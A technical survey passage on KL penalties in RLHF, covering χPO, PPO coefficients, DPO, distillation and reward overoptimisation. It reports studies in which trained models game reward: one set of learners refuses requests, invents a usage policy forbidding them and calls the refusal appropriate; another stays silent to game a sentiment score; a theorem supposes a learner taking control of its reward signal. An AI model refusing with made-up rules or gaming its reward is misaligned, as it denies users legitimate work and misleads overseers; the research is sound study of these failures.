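The ratio of the learner's probability to the reference's, averaged over the learner's responses, is one plus twice the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, when that divergence is defined with a factor of one half. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it can stay small while the possible reward error becomes large. Suppose the learner raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but the average ratio is about 101, so the reward error could be ten times as large as on the reference's own responses.

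Their method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y)/π₀(y), χPO uses

z + log z

It also clips extreme values. The added z corresponds to a χ² penalty, while the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets a response become up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference. With the χ² term, the limit is of order 1 + 1/β = 11. In the example with 1,000 rare responses, applying the combined penalty to the same estimates reduces the share of lucky responses from 62% to about 5% and gives a true success rate of 48%, slightly above the reference's.

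Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's plain reward falls short of that of any policy the dataset covers well by at most order √(C/n). Here C is that policy's average ratio, and the bound leaves out model complexity and a factor exponential in the range of rewards. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know in advance. Choosing β without using C gives a bound of order C/√n, which is ten times worse when C = 100. They also give an example in which no β lets DPO do comparably well, and show that adding supervised training on the reference's responses doesn't fix this in general.

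The later fast rates for KL with pessimism don't contradict this. They apply to the loss on the regularised objective rather than plain reward, and the protection against poorly covered responses comes from subtracting an amount from each estimate. Ji, Di and colleagues can calculate that amount by counting the labels for each response, but with a language model the same long response will rarely appear twice. χPO needs only the probabilities that the learner and the reference give to each response, which are easy to compute.

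But covering one good policy is not always enough. Some preferences don't fit any single reward function, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then an equilibrium between two competing policies, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a dataset must also cover some alternatives to that equilibrium. Chen and Zhang face a similar problem in games with several players, and obtain a fast rate without pessimism by requiring data in which one player departs from the reference while the others follow it. Since the reference is known, researchers can state this condition without first finding the equilibrium.

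## Which of these results carry over to fine-tuning a language model from human feedback?

Developers who fine-tune a language model from human feedback usually begin by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. The resulting supervised model is both the starting point and the reference for what follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and ask people which they prefer.
2. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
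3. Use reinforcement learning, often PPO, to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty for leaving the reference.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their reward model on pairs of summaries with the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This fits the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward difference of 1 means that people should prefer the better summary 73% of the time.

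In these units, with the β of 0.05 used in their main runs, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds between two summaries by e^20 (about 485 million) to give the tilted policy's odds. A modest human preference can therefore outweigh a very large difference in probability under the reference.

### Small differences per token add up

Because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, the KL for whole responses is also a sum:

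KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of Σₜ KL(learner's next-token distribution ‖ reference's)

where each term compares the two models after text that the learner has written. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses the same sum to train one model to imitate another.

A KL figure for whole responses means little without their length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token (nats are the units of KL with natural logarithms) is hard to notice. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the two next-token distributions is at most 0.07. But over 2,000 tokens the divergence adds up to 20 nats, so a typical response is hundreds of millions of times as likely under the learner as under the reference. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 1 unit of reward. In a 24-token response, the same 20 nats would be 0.83 nats per token, a much more visible change in how the model writes.

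Developers can subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token or all at once at the end. The total is the same if later rewards are not discounted, as in Stiennon and colleagues' training setup.

### Coefficients and distances in practice

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty to fine-tune a sequence model before anyone did so with large language models. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules of composition. They set β to 0.5 for melodies and 2.85 in a second experiment with drug-like molecules. These values aren't directly comparable with 0.05 because the rewards were on a different scale, with a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note. The share of notes in repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost zero. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original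 network gave its notes about the same probability as random choices among the 38 options.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

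e = (measured KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the KL is at least 20% above its target, β grows by 2% per update, which doubles it in 35 updates. If the KL is too low, β shrinks in the same way. This lets developers set the distance from the reference directly, but each change in β also changes the objective and therefore the tilted policy.

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats (0.42 per token) for making 24-token story continuations more cheerful, and 6 nats (0.25 per token) for making them more descriptive. With 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarisation experiments used fixed KL coefficients of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

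Stiennon and colleagues kept β fixed and measured the KL. The table gives three of their runs, which used the same starting model and reward model. The last column shows what the KL would be if it grew as 1/β² from the first run. If rewards for the reference policy's outputs were normally distributed with variance v, the tilted policy would follow this rule, with a KL from the reference of v/(2β²).

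| β | Measured KL (nats) | KL if proportional to 1/β² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The measured KL grows slightly faster than this, so halving β moved the learner five times as far from the reference. The final models were trained with a later reward model at β = 0.05. The 1.3-billion-parameter model ended 18 nats from the reference, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model ended 14 nats from it. The summaries were shorter than 48 tokens, so 18 nats is at least 0.37 nats per token. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

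*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's use of the same method for InstructGPT, which responds to general requests. The best KL coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Choosing β was largely trial and error at the time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports using 0.02 for most runs because the resulting KL seemed reasonable. According to the RLHF Book, developers later went back to small fixed coefficients after using adaptive ones, or dropped the penalty when training models to reason.

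### DPO: fitting the tilted policy directly

The formula for the tilted policy makes it possible to skip both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β log [πᵦ(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown β log Z cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, puts the learner in place of πᵦ and trains it to predict people's choices. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

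−log σ(z), with z = β [ℓ(w) − ℓ(l)]

where ℓ is the learner's log-ratio against the reference. In the paper's experiments, DPO matched or beat methods based on PPO with almost no tuning.

The results on coverage collapse don't carry over directly to DPO, because it doesn't sample from the learner. If each response has its own softmax score, a comparison raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's at a rate of βσ(−z). This rate isn't multiplied by the learner's probability of giving either response, so a rare response's score can rise as quickly as a common one's. However, this helps only with responses in the dataset, and Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that DPO can fail badly on responses outside it.

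The theory of the tilted policy also assumes that we can estimate from the data how strongly people prefer one response. If 73 out of 100 people prefer w, the loss is lowest when ℓ(w) − ℓ(l) is 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. If only one person has compared the two, the loss keeps falling however large the difference grows. Single labels are common, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one per comparison. If the learner is flexible enough to fit every such label, β affects how fast the log-ratios grow but doesn't stop them. Stopping early, or sharing parameters across many comparisons, can still limit them.

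### Which assumptions hold?

**Tabular or linear policies.** GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. No training run could learn a separate score for each one. Because a language model shares parameters across prompts, a few thousand comparisons can change how it responds to prompts it has never seen, but unwanted changes also spread. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on customers' prompts, performance fell on public language benchmarks, even with the KL penalty, which measures the change only on the training prompts. OpenAI reduced the damage by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting its original training text.

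Linear policies share parameters, like language models, so they are a closer model of fine-tuning. But it is unknown how well their fixed features describe a network that has moved 18 nats from its reference.

Zhao and colleagues note that earlier proofs of fast convergence mostly assume exact or unbiased gradients, or value estimates with uniformly small errors. Stiennon and colleagues estimated each gradient from a batch of 256 or 512 summaries and made four passes over every batch.

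Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes to the tilted policy by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on a known reward, the score of a classifier that detects positive reviews. To estimate the tilted policy's reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the number in their main experiments, PPO's reward was clearly lower than the tilted policy's at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the tilted policy is the right target for PPO, and that ordinary runs can stop well short of it.

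The test covers only moderate distances from the reference, because the number of samples it needs grows roughly as e^KL, from about 22,000 per prompt at 10 nats to 66 million at 18. Variation between seeds also suggests incomplete training, because if two runs with the same reward model and β end at different KLs, at least one has not reached the tilted policy.

Language models meet the full-support assumption, but it guarantees very little unless the reference gives good responses often enough. As evidence that the reference does, Zhao and colleagues cite the finding that choosing the best of several samples from it can compete with a well-tuned PPO model in open-ended conversation.

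PPO can move much further from the reference than best-of-N sampling does. Stiennon and colleagues calculate the KL for best-of-N sampling as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.2 nats for N = 512. Reaching the 18 nats of their smaller PPO model would take an N of about 180 million. Part of that distance may be unrelated to quality, since a model can change its style in ways that greatly increase the KL without increasing its reward.

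The reward model gives every response an exact score, so convergence theorems that assume a known reward can apply to that score. Theorems about how much human feedback is needed assume more, such as that some reward function in the learner's class describes people's preferences correctly. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data wasn't used in training. Some of this disagreement is noise, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for, but some may reflect lasting differences between people, which a single reward function can't represent.

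Of the assumptions behind these results, the one-step assumption fits fine-tuning best. InstructGPT's developers describe their training environment as a bandit. Writing a response takes many steps, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. But choosing a token determines the next state exactly, so maximising over tokens gives the same policy as maximising over whole responses. The one-step model does not fit conversations with several turns.

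### When the reference isn't the starting model

In these projects the learner started as a copy of the reference. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) explains, but it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

If the reference is a different model from the one the learner starts as, the penalty can be large from the first step. Suppose the learner differs from a stronger reference by 0.1 nats per token on responses of 500 tokens. The KL is then 50 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 2.5, as large as the reward difference between two responses when people prefer one of them 92% of the time. Much of the early training would go into imitating the reference, which helps if the reference is better at the task but is wasted if the two models differ only in style.

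In DPO, the choice of reference changes how much each comparison initially counts. When the learner starts at the reference, every comparison has the same initial weight, σ(0) = 0.5. If the reference favours the preferred response over the rejected one by 50 nats more than the learner does, then at β = 0.1 the initial weight is σ(5) ≈ 0.993. If it favours the rejected response by 50 nats more than the learner does, the weight is σ(−5) ≈ 0.007, and the comparison has almost no effect at first. The learner therefore picks up the reference's preferences as well as people's, and its target log-odds are the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

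A smaller β reduces this imbalance. At β = 0.01, the two weights would be 62% and 38%. A weak penalty can also work better when the reference matches the starting model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes experiments on Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, each with its own supervised version as the reference. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, generally rose as β fell, until the penalty became too weak. The best β also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO needed a stronger penalty with a 13-billion-parameter reward model than with a 70-billion-parameter one.

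### Several references at once

Developers may want a model to stay close to several others, such as one that is good at dialogue and one that is good at code. Reverse-KL penalties towards several references amount to one penalty towards their geometric mean, as the previous section explained. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also solves the forward-KL version, where the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average. The table compares the two combined references, before normalising, for two equally weighted models when one gives a response with probability 0.1 and the other with a much lower probability.

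| Second model's probability | Geometric mean (reverse KL) | Average (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Forward KL therefore keeps every response that any of the references can give. Le and colleagues had earlier optimised a lower bound on the reverse-KL objective, and this bound uses the harmonic mean instead. The harmonic mean would be only 0.00002 in the table's second row, so the approximation gives much less weight than the exact solution to responses to which the models assign very different probabilities.

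The geometric mean applies to whole responses, and taking the geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities at each step doesn't reproduce it. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the correct probability of each token also depends on how similar the models' predictions are for the rest of the response. Suppose two reference models each start a response with A half the time and B half the time. After A, their predictions are identical. After B, one gives C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Averaging token by token leaves A at 50%, but the exact solution gives it 83%, because the models' predictions match after A and differ sharply after B.

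Training with the penalty itself avoids this difficulty, because developers can subtract the weighted average of the log-ratios to the references without sampling from the references' geometric mean.

With several reference policies and n comparisons, the proven bound on the shortfall in the regularised objective still shrinks as 1/n under reverse KL, but only as 1/√n under forward KL. The reverse-KL bound contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest reward, which can make the rate almost meaningless. The factor grows from 55 at R = 1 to 485 million at R = 5.

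### When the reference is the whole target

On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student generates. It minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), which is equivalent to optimising the regularised objective with no reward and the teacher as the reference. The tilted policy is then the teacher for any β. The distance from the reference to the optimum is zero, but the student may start far from both.

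The teacher scores every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score per response. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, as the developers of Qwen3 had done before. Developers can also add a reward to the teacher's scores. LMSYS (2026) describes software that supports both versions. It also describes a test without a task reward, in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly while keeping its performance.

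A distant teacher causes some of the same problems as a distant reference. The table shows how strongly the exact gradient changes a token's score when only two tokens are possible. Positive values lower the score and negative values raise it.

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | −0.000016 | −0.9 |

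Under reverse KL, the push away from a token grows without limit as the teacher's probability for it approaches zero. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that, as a result, two sets of training responses can come from nearly identical distributions and still produce reverse-KL updates that differ by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof uses a teacher that gives some tokens extremely low probabilities, so it doesn't show that training is always unstable.

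The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. When the teacher strongly favours a token that the student rarely produces, the gradient on that token is close to zero. Policy gradient is slow for the same reason when good responses are rare. Forward KL corrects the token's probability immediately.

Moving towards a better teacher can also make the student worse for a while. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives an example with three actions.

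| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.234 |

The "halfway" column gives the midpoint of the path that natural policy gradient takes in log-probabilities, where the student gets less reward than either the starting student or the teacher. The KL to the teacher falls throughout, so the fast convergence theorems still hold, but stopping training early can leave the student worse than when it started.

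Long responses add another difficulty. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful later in the student's long outputs. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models, this training worsened performance on long chains of reasoning.

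The direction of the KL also affects how much a student can learn after distillation. In the experiments of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL consistently gave better average accuracy than forward KL during distillation, but forward KL could come out ahead once the students then trained with GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, accuracy on the MATH500 problems changed as follows:

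| Distillation | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | about 45% | about 36% |
| Forward KL | about 40% | about 45% |

The paper attributes the decline to lower entropy. Reverse KL had concentrated the student on fewer responses, leaving reinforcement learning less variety to explore.

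## Does the penalty protect against a flawed reward model?

A reward model only estimates what people want, so a language model can learn to score higher without giving better responses, or even while giving worse ones. This is called reward overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking. The RLHF Book describes an extreme case in which the language model writes nonsense. Most implementations in 2026 still used a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation.

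Staying close to the reference could help in two ways. First, reward models usually learn from responses like the reference's, so their scores should be most reliable on such responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking gets worse as the learner drifts from the reward model's training data. Second, the reference behaves acceptably, so a learner that stays close to it should do little harm even when the reward model is wrong.

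### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted policy as a posterior, the result of updating a prior belief on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the weight of evidence for each response. Maximising the regularised objective is then variational inference, a standard method that searches for the distribution closest to the posterior.

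On this view, the penalty is useful even if the reward model is perfect. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so the language model loses its variety. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong posterior from the failure to reach the right one. A flawed reward model causes the first, and better optimisation can't fix it.

The update weights reward-model errors the same as real differences in quality, so when β is small, even a modest error can greatly change a response's odds. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and the Bayesian interpretation offers no way to judge how far to trust it.

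### What a KL budget permits

Suppose the reference shows some behaviour with probability p, and the learner shows it with probability q but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. The KL divergence from the reference is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If the learner always shows the behaviour, this is log(1/p). The table gives the cost in nats for three behaviours.

| How often the reference shows it | Learner: 1% | Learner: 10% | Learner: 50% | Learner: always |
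|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

A budget of 10 nats is therefore enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference produces it once in 22,000 responses. The 18 nats that Stiennon and colleagues measured for their smaller summarisation model would be enough for a behaviour that appears once in 66 million responses. Developers who test the reference on a few thousand prompts would probably see neither behaviour.

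With a fixed β, the size of the reward model's error determines whether the learner moves this far from the reference policy. If the reward model overrates the behaviour by g relative to everything else, the tilted policy produces it more than half the time once g exceeds about β log(1/p). At β = 0.05, a behaviour that the reference policy produces one time in a million reaches this threshold when its score is about 0.69 too high. With an error of this size, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the behaviour two times out of three when they are actually indifferent.

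A KL budget limits behaviours that are rare enough under the reference policy. With a budget of K nats, a behaviour that has probability p under the reference can have probability at most (K + 0.69)/log(1/p) under the learner. For example, a string of gibberish with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ under the reference can make up at most 2.3% of the learner's responses at 10 nats. For a given budget, the limit depends only on how rare the behaviour is under the reference, so it is no tighter for harmful behaviours than for equally rare harmless ones.

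### How overoptimisation grows with distance

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much true quality a language model gains or loses as it moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

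The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects the initial gain and b reflects how quickly further optimisation stops helping. According to the formulas, the gold score falls back to zero, the initial policy's score, at four times the peak's KL for best-of-N and e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N formula came from data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

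Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so the language model could move further before its gold score fell. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL.

Random errors alone don't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, true reward rises half as much as the proxy and never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

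Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty with several coefficients. For a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the learner had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. An exact learner would behave similarly, because stopping mirror descent early gives the tilted policy for a larger β. They warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy changes, so even their runs without a penalty had some implicit regularisation.

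*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the formal result behind the Bayesian reading as only suggestive about real training. The result describes a converged run with an explicit penalty, and the paper doubts that it also holds for early stopping.

### Later tests of the 2022 result

The same kind of curve appears in methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well.

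In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters as the proxies. When the proxies gave scores without reasoning first, the learners' proxy scores rose while their gold scores eventually fell. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance, which is consistent with the 2022 finding.

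Proxies that reasoned before scoring produced learners with very high gold scores. The learners got these scores by refusing the request, making up a usage policy that forbade it, and then calling the refusal appropriate. With tricks like this, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Because the gold judge was exploitable too, experiments like these can miss overoptimisation that people would notice.

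How large a KL budget a reward model can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. However large the budget, the learner can't reliably choose better responses than the comparisons have identified. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats.

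Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as the formula predicts. They used best-of-N sampling and reweighted samples from the reference, so the result still needs testing on language models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

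A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

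Their construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. The table shows how much the learner gains by giving responses above a threshold more often, for two thresholds. The last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

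| Threshold | Reference's probability | Learner's probability | KL | Gain in average proxy reward | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 15 | 0.02 |

If these extreme scores are errors, the gain in proxy reward does not reflect better responses. In the second row, only one response in 100,000 changes, so the average quality of the responses stays almost the same. With a heavy tail, the normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β), is also infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists.

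By contrast, if quality and error both have light tails and are independent, and quality has no upper limit, the tilted policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but are large only for responses of middling quality. Selecting very high scores then picks out middling responses with large positive errors, so average quality doesn't improve.

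Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether their scores had heavy tails. Scores for responses written by a language model looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was not a useful exploit under a KL penalty.

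These reward models therefore don't seem to have the problem the theorem describes. Kwa and colleagues suggest that ordinary overoptimisation happens because errors depend on quality, as in their example with middling responses. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the theorem. Developers can also cap the reward, though this can hide real differences if the true reward has a heavy tail, as trading profits do.

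In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on rewards with artificially heavy tails. They created the tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the learner moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties, which weight large probability ratios more heavily, it rose and then levelled off. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because they used the same coefficient throughout and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL.

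The same paper describes TOMPA, a 2026 attack that finds nonsensical token sequences with abnormally high scores. Stronger searches can therefore reveal errors that earlier ones missed. However, a learner under a KL penalty can exploit these errors only if the reference policy gives the sequences a high enough probability.

### References that predict a trusted person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether the reference policy deserves so much trust. A base model learns to predict people's behaviour, and a good predictor gives some probability to actions it can't rule out. Suppose the people it learned from never take a certain action, but the base model gives that action a probability of one in 22,000. This is an excellent prediction, with a KL divergence from the people to the model of only 0.00005 nats. But a learner allowed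 a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model can take that action every time, and its KL divergence from the people is then infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more weight to those with shorter programs. For every explanation of how people behave, there is another that fits all the data so far but predicts that people will switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator gives the second explanation roughly one millionth of the weight of the first. The learner can therefore follow the second explanation with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting.

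More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The theorem is worrying if the highest rewards come from bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. The theorem assumes an imitator that no one can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

In their experiment, the learner played a teacher in a conversation, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The base model Mixtral-8x7B was the reference and also wrote the student's lines. Instead of a KL penalty, the learner had a strict limit on its KL divergence from the reference, set at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, which usually made the student say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The learner used most of the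 allowed divergence on the first few empty replies. After that, staying silent added very little because the base model predicted more silence.

GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the learner's 85% of the time when the learner had a KL budget of 10 nats, and 89% of the time when it had 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues argue that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in far fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. If so, the learner diverged more from real teachers than from the base model's predictions of them.

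The experiment supports the claim that a learner can switch a base model into a simple, unnatural pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the more worrying claim, that the best ways to earn reward are simple enough to keep the penalty small. It also used only a few training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one with 10 nats because the learner hadn't earned much reward.

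The proposed remedy is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several plausible models of the trusted person. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the learner's KL from this reference is at least its KL from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. No one yet knows how to approximate this reference for a large language model.

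Replacing KL with total variation would weaken the protection. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the learner take a harmful action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it, whereas any finite KL limit rules that action out.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

In problems with many steps, the learner can choose nearly the same actions as the reference but reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

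The action-level penalty is averaged over time, so it can make drift from the reference policy look small. Limiting the total KL would also limit changes in the outcome, but it might leave the learner little room to improve in a long task.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in occupancy, meaning how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over what the reference does, and measure gains in standard deviations. They prove that

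(true gain) ≥ (1/r) [(proxy gain) − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² is the learner's occupancy divided by the reference's, averaged over what the learner does, minus one. If the learner raises a one-in-a-million event to 1%, χ² is about 100. Even with r = 0.9, the proxy reward must then rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs in four environments with many steps and one language-model task. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

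| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action-level KL | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The action-level KL penalty prevented a collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it left the learner little or no better than the reference. These results use the coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, which developers normally can't observe. Occupancy penalties are also harder to apply, because they require a second network to estimate how the learner's occupancy differs from the reference's.

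When a language model gives only one response to each prompt, occupancy and action probabilities are equivalent, so the last row compares KL with χ² on the same distribution. The KL result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because it is compared with continued training rather than early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on occupancy and on action probabilities to differ once developers train language models on long conversations or tool use.

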